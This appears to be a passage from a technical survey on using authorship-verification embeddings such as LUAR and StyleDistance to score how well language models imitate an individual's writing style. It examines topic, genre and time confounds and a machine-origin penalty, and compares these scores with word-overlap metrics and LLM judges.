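Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, designed a test in which content gives no help. Each item starts with two anchor sentences that have the same meaning but differ in style, such as "Are you one of their fans?" and "r u a fan of them or something?". A second pair, about a doctor's bad haircut, also has a formal and an informal version. The task is to match the two formal sentences and the two informal ones. Given anchors A1 and A2, sentences S1 and S2 and a similarity measure sim, the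 program matches A1 with S1 and A2 with S2 if

(1 − sim(A1, S1))² + (1 − sim(A2, S2))² < (1 − sim(A1, S2))² + (1 − sim(A2, S1))²

and swaps them if the left side is larger. Of the 1,830 items, 815 concern formality and 815 simplicity. The remaining 200 cover contractions and number substitutions such as "4ever". For formality and simplicity, Wegmann and Nguyen kept only items that at least three of five human annotators had solved.

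The language model BERT was the most accurate of 18 measures, getting 77% of the items right, compared with 50% for guessing. Punctuation frequencies got 56%, three-character sequences 55% and the share of function words 53%. These classical measures did poorly, but the items are single sentences, which are far too short for stable counts.

Wegmann and colleagues later made the test harder by making style and content point to different answers. The program gets an anchor sentence, perhaps an informal one, and has to choose between an informal sentence about something else and a formal paraphrase of the anchor. RoBERTa, the language model they started from, scored 0.80 on the plain test but only 0.05 on this one, because it nearly always chose the paraphrase. Authorship training without topic control raised the harder test's score to as much as 0.24, and training on same-conversation pairs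 raised it to 0.42, still below the 0.5 that guessing would get.

The improvement was also uneven. The best network scored 0.69 on formality but 0.04 on contractions and 0.03 on number substitutions. On the plain test, scores fell from 0.80 to about 0.71 after authorship training, though flawed items may explain part of the drop. The researchers read 55 of the simplicity items that the networks got wrong only after this training and judged 50 of them ambiguous.

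*STEB* includes a broader version of the style-against-content test and pairs of passages graded by how much their topics reveal about whether they share an author. Its results for three widely used embeddings are below. The LUAR results are for the better of two versions at retrieval.

| | Author retrieval (MRR) | Pairs where topic helps (AUC) | Pairs where topic doesn't help (AUC) | Style against content (accuracy) |
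|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Wegmann model | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| StyleDistance | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

LUAR loses its lead on pairs where topic doesn't help, but the other two models are not much better on those pairs. StyleDistance had an advantage in the last column because its training data overlapped with two of the eleven datasets. Without those two datasets, its lead over the Wegmann model shrinks to about two percentage points.

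The better embedding depends on the comparison. Benchmarks such as LongLaMP compare a generated text with the user's real text for the same prompt, so a high LUAR similarity may partly reflect their shared subject. An evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing the generated text with the user's writing on other subjects. Switching to StyleDistance would also help, although the STEL items it does well on test for features such as formality, not for individual authorship.

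### Training on one kind of writing and testing on another

The "U" in LUAR stands for "universal". Rivera Soto and colleagues tested whether its representations are universal by training a separate model on each of three collections and testing each model on all three. The table gives recall at 8 as a percentage.

| Tested on | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Amazon | Trained on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
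| Reddit comments | 66 | 24 | 12 |
| Amazon reviews | 69 | 83 | 29 |
| Fan fiction | 42 | 36 | 51 |

They concluded that neural authorship models are not universal in general. The Reddit model transfers best, which they attribute to both the size of its training data and the variety of topics on Reddit. When they cut the training set from a million Reddit authors to 100,000, recall on fan fiction fell from 42% to 37%, about the same as for the Amazon model, which also had 100,000 authors. But adding several hundred thousand more Amazon reviewers barely helped, so extra authors seem to be useful mainly when they write about varied subjects.

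Randomly blanking out 45% of the word pieces in the Amazon training data raised recall on Reddit from 24% to 26% without hurting performance on Amazon reviews.

Alshomary and colleagues reran these tests with their modification of LUAR, which uses every layer of the network. It did better than a retrained LUAR whenever the training and test collections differed. The gains were largest after training on fan fiction, when recall rose from 37% to 57% on Amazon reviews and from 15% to 21% on Reddit. After training on Reddit, the gains on the other collections were under one percentage point, and recall on Reddit itself fell from 70% to 68%. Evaluators of personalized text mostly use a LUAR trained on Reddit, so on this evidence they would gain little by switching to the modified version.

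In all of these tests, the two texts in each comparison come from the same collection. An evaluator who has only a user's emails and wants to score a generated essay faces a harder problem, because the two texts differ in genre. Wang describes an experiment in which 21 students each wrote in six genres on six topics. A classifier identified the writer 94% of the time when the topic was new to it and 82% of the time when the genre was new. Wang also reports that one system in a 2023 verification contest scored 0.888 on pairs of essays and emails but 0.535 on pairs of interviews and emails. The 0.888 is probably too high, since the organisers found that training and test data overlapped for the essay and email pairs.

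### Genre, time and AI assistance

The most detailed evidence on such mismatches comes from German texts. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AVShift from a fan-fiction website whose members write stories, review each other's stories and chat in a forum. It has over 150,000 pairs of texts from 2004 to 2025. To make topic less useful as a clue, they paired each author's stories only if they came from different works, reviews only if they discussed different stories, and forum posts only if they came from different threads.

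The researchers report F1, which combines precision (the share of "same author" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of same-author pairs that the system finds). Half of the pairs have the same author, so a system that labeled every pair "same author" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A score near 0.67 does not by itself show that a system can tell authors apart.

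The strongest system was a version of Google's Gemma language model with 31 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict whether two texts have the same author. It scored 0.89 on pairs of reviews, 0.80 on pairs of stories and 0.78 on pairs of forum posts. Its score on reviews was about 0.2 lower when it was trained on pairs of stories or forum posts instead of reviews. Training on a mixture of genres worked best when the two texts came from different genres, with a score of 0.77 on pairs of one review and one forum post.

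Some of these differences could come from text length, since stories are much longer than reviews. In a second round, Kiefer and colleagues therefore fixed every text at 500 words and gave all systems equally small training sets. Reviews remained the easiest genre, at 0.86 against 0.74 for the other two. Scores for pairs that crossed genres fell to 0.67–0.68, about what a system would score by always giving the same answer. The researchers attribute this drop to the smaller training sets. These scores may therefore be too pessimistic, but they suggest that verifying authorship across genres takes a lot of training data.

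They also examined why genre matters, using a set of more than 4,000 countable features. For each feature, they compared how much it varies within one author's writing across genres (σ_within) with how much it varies between authors (σ_between):

stability = 1 − σ_within / σ_between

A feature has positive stability if it differs more between people than within one person's writing. Between reviews and forum posts, 85% of features had positive stability. Between reviews and stories, only 48% did, so about half of the features differed at least as much between one person's reviews and stories as between people. Many of the least stable features were fragments of past-tense verbs such as *hatte* ("had"), which are common in stories whoever writes them. Function-word pairs and repeated exclamation marks were among the most stable. However, the most stable features varied with the genres compared,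 and the top 100 for one pair of genres overlapped by at most 27% with the top 100 for another.

Embeddings behaved similarly in an English test on news articles and tweets by the same journalists. A multilingual style embedding with a fixed threshold scored 0.88 on pairs of articles but 0.69 on pairs of an article and a tweet. The fine-tuned Gemma reached 0.87 on the mixed pairs, so the texts contained enough evidence to recognise the author. Personalization researchers generally use off-the-shelf embeddings, and this comparison suggests that a change of genre weakens these more than it weakens a model trained for the task.

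The time between texts also had a large effect. F1 was 0.90 for reviews written within a year of each other and 0.69 for reviews nine to ten years apart. For stories and forum posts, it fell by only about 0.08, but from a lower starting point. Kiefer and colleagues took these pairs from the whole corpus, so some of the authors had probably appeared in the training data, and scores for new authors may be lower. Wang's survey includes a similar result for six nineteenth-century French novelists. The average probability a classifier gave that two works by the same novelist shared an author fell from 0.949 for works at most a year apart to 0.811 for works fifteen years apart.

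AVShift shows no comparable effect from the arrival of AI writing assistants. Kiefer and colleagues divided the corpus into four periods and tested on each after training on the other three, using only pairs written within three years of each other. Scores for 2023–2025 were not consistently lower, and forum posts had their best score, 0.74, in that period. But nobody knows which of these texts involved AI, and fan-fiction writers are often hostile to it, so they may hardly have used it.

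In an experiment that Wang describes, which controlled the amount of AI editing, heavy rewriting by a language model cut LUAR's accuracy at attributing blogs by 66.5 percentage points, compared with 15 points for a conventional grammar corrector. The same heavy rewriting made no significant difference on a collection of news stories, because each journalist covered a fixed beat and could still be identified by subject.

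### Choosing a user's reference texts

These results affect which of a user's texts are suitable for comparison. One way to interpret a similarity score is to see where it falls between two averages. The same-author ceiling is the average score between genuine texts by one author, and the cross-author floor is the average between genuine texts by different authors. Both should come from pairs of texts that differ in genre and age in the same way as the generated text and its reference texts.

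Suppose, with invented figures, that a user's emails have an average similarity of 0.76 to each other, but her real essays have an average similarity of only 0.66 to her emails. A generated essay that scores 0.66 against the emails is then as close to them as her own essays are, yet it would look like a failure against the email ceiling of 0.76. A developer could raise the score by giving the essay shorter sentences and more contractions, as in an email, but this would make it less like her real essays. If she has never written an essay, the developer could estimate the ceiling and floor from other people who have written both emails and essays.

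Old samples cause a similar problem. If a user's reviews from 2016 no longer resemble her current ones, a model that matches them closely is imitating how she used to write. Recent samples reduce this risk, but they are more likely to have been written or edited with an AI assistant, so the model may be partly matching the assistant's style. Where possible, the reference texts should be recent, of the same genre and written without AI help, though few users will have many that meet all three conditions.

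Even with ideal samples, success on human writing is only a minimum requirement, because the different-author texts in these experiments come from people writing as themselves. None comes from a language model that had read the author's work and was imitating its style. The closest cases are the paraphrasing and rewriting experiments, where a machine reworded an author's text without trying to keep the style, and LUAR mostly failed to match the result to the author.

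Recognizing an author is also easier than imitating one, because a single reliable quirk can be enough to identify someone. When Wegmann and colleagues sorted Reddit comments into seven clusters with their best embedding, 97% of the comments in one cluster had no final punctuation mark. In another, 90% used curly apostrophes, which almost never appeared in the other six. Apostrophe shape helps tell Reddit users apart, but it often depends on the device or app. A generated email could match a person's phrasing and tone and still get a lower similarity score because it has straight apostrophes where the person's own emails have curly ones.

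## Tests on text generated to imitate an author

Wang, Tripto and colleagues had language models imitate ordinary writers and scored the results with authorship methods, as did Sawant. Both studies concluded that giving a model samples of someone's writing is not enough to get a convincing imitation. The scores are harder to interpret, because some generated texts scored very well although the model had seen nothing by the author, and others scored worse than texts by unrelated people.

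### Four genres, with and without examples

For *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues collected news articles by 50 journalists, emails by 150 Enron employees, and posts by 100 bloggers and 100 Reddit users. They kept half of each person's texts for testing, about 40,000 in all. GPT-4.1 summarised each of these, and another model then wrote a new text from the summary, in the same genre and at about the same length. In one condition, the prompt also contained five randomly chosen texts by the author and an instruction to imitate them. In the other, the model got only the summary, genre and length, which contain almost no information about how the author writes.

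The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, though DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote only with examples. The researchers scored the results in four ways:

- Attribution: a classifier ranks all the authors in the genre, and a text counts as a success if the target author is in the top five.
- Verification: the pair classifiers described earlier compare the generated text with the real text behind the summary.
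- Style distance: the Mahalanobis distance to the author's style model.
- AI detection: GPTZero, a commercial detector, labels the text as human or machine-written.

All four methods worked reasonably well on the human-written test texts. The correct author ranked in the top five for 80–96% of texts, depending on the genre. The verifiers judged 88–91% of pairs correctly, and GPTZero labelled over 99% of texts as human. In 69–82% of cases, a text was closer to its own author's style model than to those of other authors.

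These are the results for GPT-4o, as percentages of its texts:

| | News | Emails | Forum posts | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author in top five, with examples | 86.6 | 59.7 | 27.1 | 39.4 |
| Author in top five, without | 83.9 | 28.6 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
| Verified as same author, with examples | 95.3 | 96.2 | 63.7 | 19.4 |
| Verified as same author, without | 93.1 | 85.0 | 56.7 | 8.2 |
| Labelled human, with examples | 0.1 | 16.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
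| Labelled human, without | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The verifiers accepted 95.3% of GPT-4o's news articles as the journalist's own work when the model had seen examples of the journalist's writing, and 93.1% when it hadn't. Without examples, the model could imitate the journalist's style only by accident, so nearly all of the 95.3% must come from something else the generated and real articles share, most likely genre or topic.

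Genre alone can't explain why the verifiers accepted so many of GPT-4o's articles. The researchers trained and tested the verifiers on pairs of news articles, 60% of which had different authors, so a verifier that accepted every pair would have been wrong about 60% of them. The verifiers misclassified 10.8% of all pairs. Even if every error had been a false match, they would have accepted only 10.8 / 60 = 18% of the different-author pairs. They accepted GPT-4o's articles at about five times that rate.

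Shared topics are a better explanation. GPT-4o wrote its article from a summary of the real one, so both articles report the same events. Each journalist in this collection also tends to cover the same few subjects, so a classifier can learn that two articles on the same subject usually share an author. This fits the attribution results, in which the classifier put the right journalist in its top five out of 50 for 83.9% of the articles written without examples, compared with 10% for random guessing. Wang, Tripto and colleagues also attribute the high scores without examples largely to overlapping content.

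The examples did help with emails and blogs, roughly doubling the attribution score. Similarity in meaning to the real text barely changed (from 0.76 to 0.77 across all genres), so the gain probably came mostly from wording, punctuation and layout. The examples may also have supplied names and phrases that recur in a person's emails.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues conclude that language models imitate people better in structured genres such as news and email than in blogs and forums. The verification scores for models given examples of a person's writing seem to support this, but the scores without examples cast doubt on it. Examples raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 2.1 points on news, to 95.3%, and by 11.1 points on emails, 7.0 on forum posts and 11.2 on blogs. By this measure, the model learned least from the journalists' examples, though its news score could have risen by at most 6.9 points.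 A developer who saw only the 95.3% could easily overestimate how much the model had learned about the journalists' styles.

The study has no control for verification that compares each generated article with a different journalist's report of the same event. If the verifiers accepted those pairs just as often, their results would not depend on the target author.

The table also shows that a text can pass verification even when a detector easily identifies it as machine-written. GPTZero labelled only 0.1% of GPT-4o's news articles as human, yet the verifiers accepted nearly all of them. It labelled 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails as human when the model was given examples. The researchers suspect that GPTZero is better at recognising text from GPT models, so the difference may be little evidence of which model imitated people better.

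### Choosing and adding examples

Wang, Tripto and colleagues also tried to improve the imitations by changing the prompt. They used a smaller set of 160 authors with ten test texts each, and averaged the results of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

Increasing the number of examples from two to ten made little difference to any of the four measures. The models may have already learned what they could from two examples, or they may have kept improving in ways the measures don't detect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

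Choosing examples on the same topic as the text to be written lowered the attribution score from 69% to 36% on emails and from 44% to 22% on blogs. The researchers suggest that texts on a single topic show less of an author's stylistic range. But the share of texts closest to the right author's style model was almost the same as before (72% against 70% on emails, and 83% both times on blogs). If the imitations had become so much worse, that share would probably have dropped too.

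Choosing examples about as long as the target text changed the attribution and verification results by at most about two points. It lowered the style-model figure in every genre, with a drop of 15 points on forum posts. GPTZero labelled 52% of the forum posts as human, up from 11%, but labelled fewer emails as human than before.

Finally, the researchers gave the models the opening of the real text, up to 50 words, and scored only the continuation. GPTZero labeled more of the results as human in every genre, but attribution fell from 69% to 61% on emails and from 44% to 39% on blogs. Adding genuine text to what the model already had seems unlikely to make its imitation worse, so the drop is some evidence against attribution as a measure of imitation, unless the continuations were shorter and gave the classifier less text to work with.

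The measures disagree most about blogs. In this smaller set, the verifiers accepted 19% of the generated posts, but 83% were closest to the right blogger's style model. The style-model figure for real blog posts in the full test set was similar (82%), but that set had twice as many bloggers. The style-model figure depends only on whether a post is closer to its target than to other bloggers, so a post can count as a match without being close enough for the verifiers to accept it as the target's own work.

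### PersonalBench

Sawant found and measured this same pattern. He published the results of a single experiment twice, as a workshop paper in April 2026 and as a longer preprint in August. The experiment used 50 people from the same collection of blogs that Wang, Tripto and colleagues used. The bloggers' posts date from 1999 to 2004 and average about 200 words. The generator was a compressed version of Qwen 3 32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model, that runs on a desktop computer.

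For each blogger, the model wrote five posts by each of four methods, which makes 1,000 posts. Every prompt contained a neutral summary of a real post in one or two sentences, because using the post's own first sentence would have given away some of the blogger's style. The methods differed in what else the model received:

- No personalization: nothing else. This is the control.
- Few-shot: five of the blogger's posts. According to the preprint, the prompt also told the model to match their style, but the workshop paper describes this method as having no explicit instruction.
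- Profile extraction: a description of the blogger's style, which the model had written earlier after reading up to ten posts. It did not see the posts again.
- Contrastive: posts by the blogger, posts by three other people whose style the model should avoid, and statistics such as average sentence length.

Sawant pooled the five posts from each method and used LUAR to compare them with five of the blogger's real posts. With that much text, LUAR separates these bloggers well (AUC 0.96). The average similarities were:

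| Compared with a blogger's real posts | LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| Other real posts by the same blogger (ceiling) | 0.756 |
| Real posts by a different blogger (floor) | 0.626 |
| Few-shot | 0.508 |
| Profile extraction | 0.502 |
| Contrastive | 0.494 |
| No personalization | 0.484 |

Even the best method scored 0.118 below the floor, so on average the imitations were less similar to the blogger's writing than a randomly chosen stranger's posts were. The methods differ by only 0.024, and each average has a margin of error of about 0.02. The LUAR scores are therefore little evidence that showing the model five of someone's posts was better than showing it nothing. An LLM judge, by contrast, clearly preferred profile extraction. Sawant repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with ten bloggers and GLM-4 32B, a model from another developer. The averages ranged from 0.417 to 0.576, again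 below the floor.

In one of the preprint's examples, a blogger had marked an anniversary with a list of links to posts from exactly a year before. Without personalization, the model produced a polished essay titled "Looking Back: A Year of Reflection". With profile extraction, it opened with "Cheers!!!" and then reflected on how time flies. It had picked up the blogger's informality but still wrote an essay instead of a list. The summary in the prompt hadn't mentioned any links.

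Sawant also compared the generated posts with real posts by bloggers they were not meant to imitate. The generated posts had an average similarity of 0.497 to the target blogger's posts and 0.459 to the other bloggers' posts. The difference is 0.038, while the corresponding difference for human posts is 0.756 − 0.626 = 0.130. The AUC for telling the target from the other bloggers was 0.632, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

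The imitations therefore do resemble the right person more than others, but it's unclear how much of this comes from personalization. The 0.497 is the average of all four methods, including the control, in which the model saw none of the blogger's writing. The three methods that used it averaged 0.501, only 0.017 more than the control. Every prompt also summarised one of the blogger's own posts, so some of the 0.038 may come from the blogger's usual subjects.

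### Whether the human floor is the right zero

A score below the floor means that some other blogger's posts would have had a higher LUAR similarity to the target blogger's writing than the generated posts did. This is a strange measure of how much of the target's style the model captured, because the generated posts resemble the target more than they resemble other people.

Even when their styles differ, two human bloggers are both people who were writing in the early 2000s and posting whatever they liked. Qwen's posts share none of these traits. They also all follow an instruction to write two or three paragraphs on a given subject, and Sawant acknowledges that this difference in format may have widened the gap. A human blogger reaches the floor of 0.626 without imitating anyone, but there is no reason to expect a machine to reach it too.

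A fairer zero for generated text is the similarity between generated posts and the wrong bloggers, 0.459. It is 0.167 below the human floor. Suppose that this is a fixed penalty, which generated posts incur no matter whom they are compared with. Adding it back to the score for the right blogger gives 0.497 + 0.167 = 0.664, which is above the human floor. The position of the generated text between "stranger" and "same person" then depends entirely on the choice of zero:

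with the human floor: (0.497 − 0.626) / 0.130 = −0.99

with the wrong-author zero: (0.497 − 0.459) / 0.130 = 0.29

On the first scale, the imitations score below a stranger's posts by as much as the blogger's own posts score above the stranger's. On the second, the imitations score 29% of the way from the stranger's posts to the blogger's.

The second number also calls for caution, since the penalty may not be fixed. It could shrink as imitations improve. LUAR might also respond less to differences in style when the text is unlike anything in its training data, in which case 0.038 would represent a larger stylistic difference in generated text than in human text. The gap also depends on how much text is compared. When Sawant compared single posts, the best method was 0.030 below the floor (0.368 against 0.398), but when he pooled five of the same posts, it was 0.118 below. A reported gap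 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much text was used.

The ceiling doesn't have this problem, because a perfect imitation would contain no traces of the machine and would score about as well as the blogger's real posts. Whether an evaluator should penalise such traces in imperfect imitations depends on the purpose. If someone wants to send an email that her friends will believe she wrote, phrases typical of a chatbot are a failure, and it is useful to know that a stranger's email would have been more convincing. If a developer wants to know which of two systems has learned more about each user, the penalty is unhelpful, and it could reverse the ranking if the system that learned more also sounded more like a machine.

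### Is LUAR detecting machine origin?

There is good evidence that style embeddings can recognise machine-written text without being trained to. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) trained a version of LUAR on comments that five million Reddit users posted between 2015 and 2019, before chatbots were in general use. They had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 write Amazon reviews in the style of real reviewers, and added existing collections of machine-written text from four other domains.

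Given ten short documents written by a particular model, a program had to find more text by the same model. It ranked other sets of ten documents by their similarity to these, ideally placing the model's own sets above the human ones. The researchers scored the rankings with a version of AUC that considers only thresholds at which the program would wrongly flag at most 1% of the human sets. Random ranking would still score 0.5. LUAR scored 0.958, the Wegmann model 0.933 and the meaning-based SBERT 0.716. Replacing LUAR with the Wegmann model would therefore probably not solve the problem.

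In Sawant's data, Qwen's imitations of different bloggers were more alike than real posts by the same blogger. Posts imitating two different bloggers had an average LUAR similarity of 0.858, compared with 0.756 for two sets of real posts by a single blogger.

In the workshop paper, Sawant considers the objection that LUAR is only detecting machine origin, and gives three replies.

His main reply is that LUAR can distinguish generated posts by the blogger they are supposed to imitate. Sets of generated posts with the same target had an average similarity of 0.932, against 0.858 for different targets, and the AUC was 0.918. He is right that the AUC would be 0.5 if LUAR detected only machine origin, but the 0.918 may be due more to topic than to style. For each blogger, all four methods generated just five posts each, from the same five summaries. According to the preprint, scores are based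 on five pooled posts throughout. If that applies here, every same-target pair consists of two methods' posts about the same five subjects, while different-target pairs are about different subjects. LUAR could then get a high AUC even if none of the posts resembled the blogger's style. Using separate summaries for the two sets would have avoided this.

Sawant also points out that the similarities are graded, averaging 0.918 between texts by Qwen, 0.839 between texts by GLM-4, 0.753 between a text by one model and a text by the other, and 0.45–0.49 between generated and human texts. A detector that only separated human from machine text would not distinguish between the two models. But the gradation would be expected if LUAR treats each model as an author with its own style, and the two models as rather similar authors, so it doesn't show that a higher score means a better match with the blogger.

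LUAR does respond to the method of personalization, since GLM-4's scores varied by 0.16 from one method to another. But a method could raise the score just by making the text less like a chatbot's. For example, samples of almost any blog might get the model to write more casually, which would make its posts more like bloggers' posts in general. Comparing each method's posts with those of bloggers they weren't meant to imitate would show whether this had happened, but Sawant reports that comparison only for Qwen's four methods combined.

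The most likely explanation of Sawant's results seems to be that LUAR scores reflect the author's style, but machine origin lowers every score by a large amount. The replies are all compatible with this explanation, and they rule out the extreme view that LUAR measures only machine origin.

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) found signs of the same penalty in emails, text messages and tweets. They gave GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and had it rewrite somebody else's text in that person's style. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several versions and voted on them. None was consistently better than the others. Six verification methods, including LUAR, mostly rejected the imitations.

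They then compared this with how often each method rejected genuine texts by other people. LUAR rejected the imitations more often than the genuine texts in all three genres, although one would expect imitations to be harder to reject. On emails, its rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations, in relative terms. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of the genuine emails by other people, which is a weak result. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR may be inadvertently detecting AI text. They found that GPT-4o's texts had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the target authors' writing, whereas people tend to reuse their favourite words and phrases.

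Two other methods, LambdaG, which compares grammar, and a version of the impostors method, were slightly less likely to reject an imitation than a stranger's text. They may therefore be better suited than LUAR to scoring personalized text, although the differences were small and GPT-4o was the only model tested. Masking content words doesn't explain the advantage alone, because n-gram tracing, which counts shared character sequences, also used masked text, and its rejection rate on emails rose by 40%.

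These results seem to contradict those of Wang, Tripto and colleagues, whose verifiers accepted 96% of GPT-4o's emails. Both studies used emails from Enron. Zeng and Nini attribute the difference to the verifiers, which Wang, Tripto and colleagues had trained themselves. But the content of the emails also differed. Wang, Tripto and colleagues compared each generated email with a real one about the same matters, while Zeng and Nini's generated emails covered a third person's affairs. The shared topic may have raised the acceptance rate to 96%, which would explain why the rate was lower without it. An experiment that changed only the verifiers or only the topic would be more conclusive.

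### Results for newer models

All of the models in these experiments are now well behind the best ones. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a person or an AI had written a document's prose, and which of the two had come up with its ideas. GPT-4o got both right 27% of the time, while the best current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, do so 91% of the time. Judging writing is a different skill from imitating it, but today's models are very likely better at imitation too than GPT-4o or a compressed Qwen 3 32B.

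The most recent test of imitation, Gupta and Ishihara's *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), used models from around the beginning of 2026. The researchers chose 100 Amazon reviewers whose reviews were especially consistent in style. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words, and had it imitate that person in a review of a different kind of product. They tried a simple prompt and a more detailed one that described what to imitate and prohibited copying sentences. They counted an imitation as successful if its LUAR distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the person's real reviews was below 0.265, the threshold that best separated same-author from different-author pairs of real reviews.

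| | Distance, simple prompt | Distance, detailed prompt | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.5% |

Real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. By this measure, four of the six models wrote reviews that were less like the author's than a stranger's were, as in Sawant's experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well as a stranger. Only Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better, largely by copying whole sentences from the examples, even when instructed not to.

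The same doubts about the zero apply here, because the 0.37 comes from pairs of human reviewers and no generated reviews were compared with the wrong reviewer. There is also direct evidence that LUAR's vectors contain information about machine origin. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on the vectors to identify whether a person or one of the six models had written a review. It was right for 86.5% of all reviews and more than 95% of human reviews. All the machine-written reviews in this test imitated particular people.

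Reviewers whose own reviews were more alike were easier to imitate. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rank correlation between reviewers' consistency and how easily they were imitated was 0.66. How distinctive a reviewer was compared with other people had no reliable effect. A single ceiling for all users is therefore misleading. The 100 reviewers' own reviews were only 0.13 apart, so an imitation at the general same-author average of 0.20 would still have been noticeably unlike their writing. A developer who has enough text should calculate a separate ceiling for each user.

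Text from the latest models is still recognisable as theirs. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models, some released as recently as October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The prompts didn't ask the models to imitate anyone, and imitation might have hidden some of their habits. But if those habits survive imitation as they did in early 2026, LUAR will probably penalise the newer models too.

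All of these imitations relied on prompting. Sawant suggests that training a model on each user's writing could change its underlying style more, and proposes measuring such methods against his floor and ceiling. The floor alone would not be enough, because a system can become more similar to the target without learning more about the user. Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises a system's similarity to the target from 0.50 to 0.62. If its similarity to the wrong authors also rises, from 0.46 to 0.58, the system has only become less recognisable as a machine. If that similarity stays at 0.46, the whole improvement is specific to the user.

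## Authorship scores compared with word overlap and LLM judges

Instead of using authorship methods, developers commonly count the words that an imitation shares with the author's real text or ask an LLM to judge the imitation. If authorship methods measure imitation better, they should outperform both alternatives on a task with known answers.

### Choosing the closer of two texts

Jangra and colleagues set such a task. Each metric gets a reference text and two candidates, and has to pick the candidate closer to the reference in style. The 636 items come from eight collections: short stories, song lyrics, Reuters news, Enron emails, scientific abstracts, blogs, Amazon food reviews and short Reddit posts. Each item has three versions:

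- Different domain: one candidate is by the author of the reference. The other is by someone else and is a different kind of text, such as lyrics instead of news.
- Different author: both candidates are the same kind of text as the reference, but only one is by its author.
- Personalized or not: GPT-4o wrote both candidates from the same prompt, but it saw a sample of the author's writing for only one of them. That one counts as the right answer.

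For the third version, GPT-4o had first guessed what prompt a user might have written to get one of the author's real texts. That text is the reference, so all three texts cover the same subject.

Word-overlap metrics and embeddings pick the candidate that is more similar to the reference. A judge reads all three texts and answers "A", "B", "Both" or "None". The embeddings were StyleDistance and the Wegmann model, and the comparison didn't include LUAR. These are the shares of right answers, where guessing would get 0.5:

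| | Different domain | Different author | Personalized or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.869 | 0.700 | 0.631 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| METEOR | 0.783 | 0.654 | 0.547 |
| Wegmann model | 0.910 | 0.670 | 0.558 |
| StyleDistance | 0.926 | 0.665 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (judge) | 0.693 | 0.679 | 0.601 |
| o4-mini (judge) | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.597 |
| gpt-4.1 (judge) | 0.961 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

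OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was reliably the best in the first two versions. In the third, which is closest to what developers need, its lead over BLEU and ROUGE-L could be due to chance. StyleDistance was barely better than guessing, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.61. BLEU got about 36 more of the 636 items right than StyleDistance, but their intervals overlap, so BLEU may not actually be better.

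According to Jangra and colleagues, accuracy fell by 38% from the first and easiest version to the third and hardest for style embeddings, 27% for word-overlap metrics and only 11% for LLM judges. The 11% is an average over seven judges, and it makes them look steadier than they are because the smallest ones did far worse than guessing on the easiest version. They often answered "Both" or "None", which counts as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.157 on the easiest version to 0.418 on the hardest, which pulls the average drop down. A prompt that forced it to choose A or B brought its average to 0.51, so it was only guessing. The two best judges, gpt-4.1 and o4-mini, fell by 29% and 35%.

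A more informative comparison is the share of its lead over guessing that each metric kept, which was 39% for gpt-4.1, 36% for BLEU, 23% for o4-mini and 18% for StyleDistance.

### Why the embeddings lose most

Jangra and colleagues attribute the drop to how the two embeddings were trained. Others had trained them to separate texts that differ in style, which works well when one candidate is a song and the other a news story, but badly when one model has written both from the same prompt.

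In Jangra and colleagues' tests, StyleDistance gave the right candidate an average cosine similarity 0.19 higher than the wrong one in the different-domain version, 0.05 higher in the different-author version and 0.01 higher in the third version. The standard deviations of this gap were 0.13, 0.12 and 0.05. The embedding picks the right candidate whenever the gap is positive, so its accuracy depends on the ratio of the average gap to its standard deviation. These ratios are about 1.5, 0.4 and 0.2. If the gaps are normally distributed, they imply accuracies of about 93%, 66% and 58%, almost exactly what Jangra and colleagues observed. Personalization moved the text in the right direction on average, but by much less than the random variation between items.

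The machine-origin penalty that lowered LUAR scores in Sawant's experiment can't explain this result by itself. GPT-4o wrote both candidates, so a penalty of the same size for each would cancel out.

GPT-4o, which generated the texts, may also have contributed to the embeddings' low scores. The right answer in the third version is whichever text GPT-4o wrote after seeing the sample, whether or not it used the sample. When Jangra and colleagues read some of the texts, they found that GPT-4o often missed ellipses, unusual capitalisation and slang. If the sample made no difference to a text's style, no measure of style could do better than chance. Poor imitation therefore explains part of the embeddings' low scores, but the experiment can't show how much.

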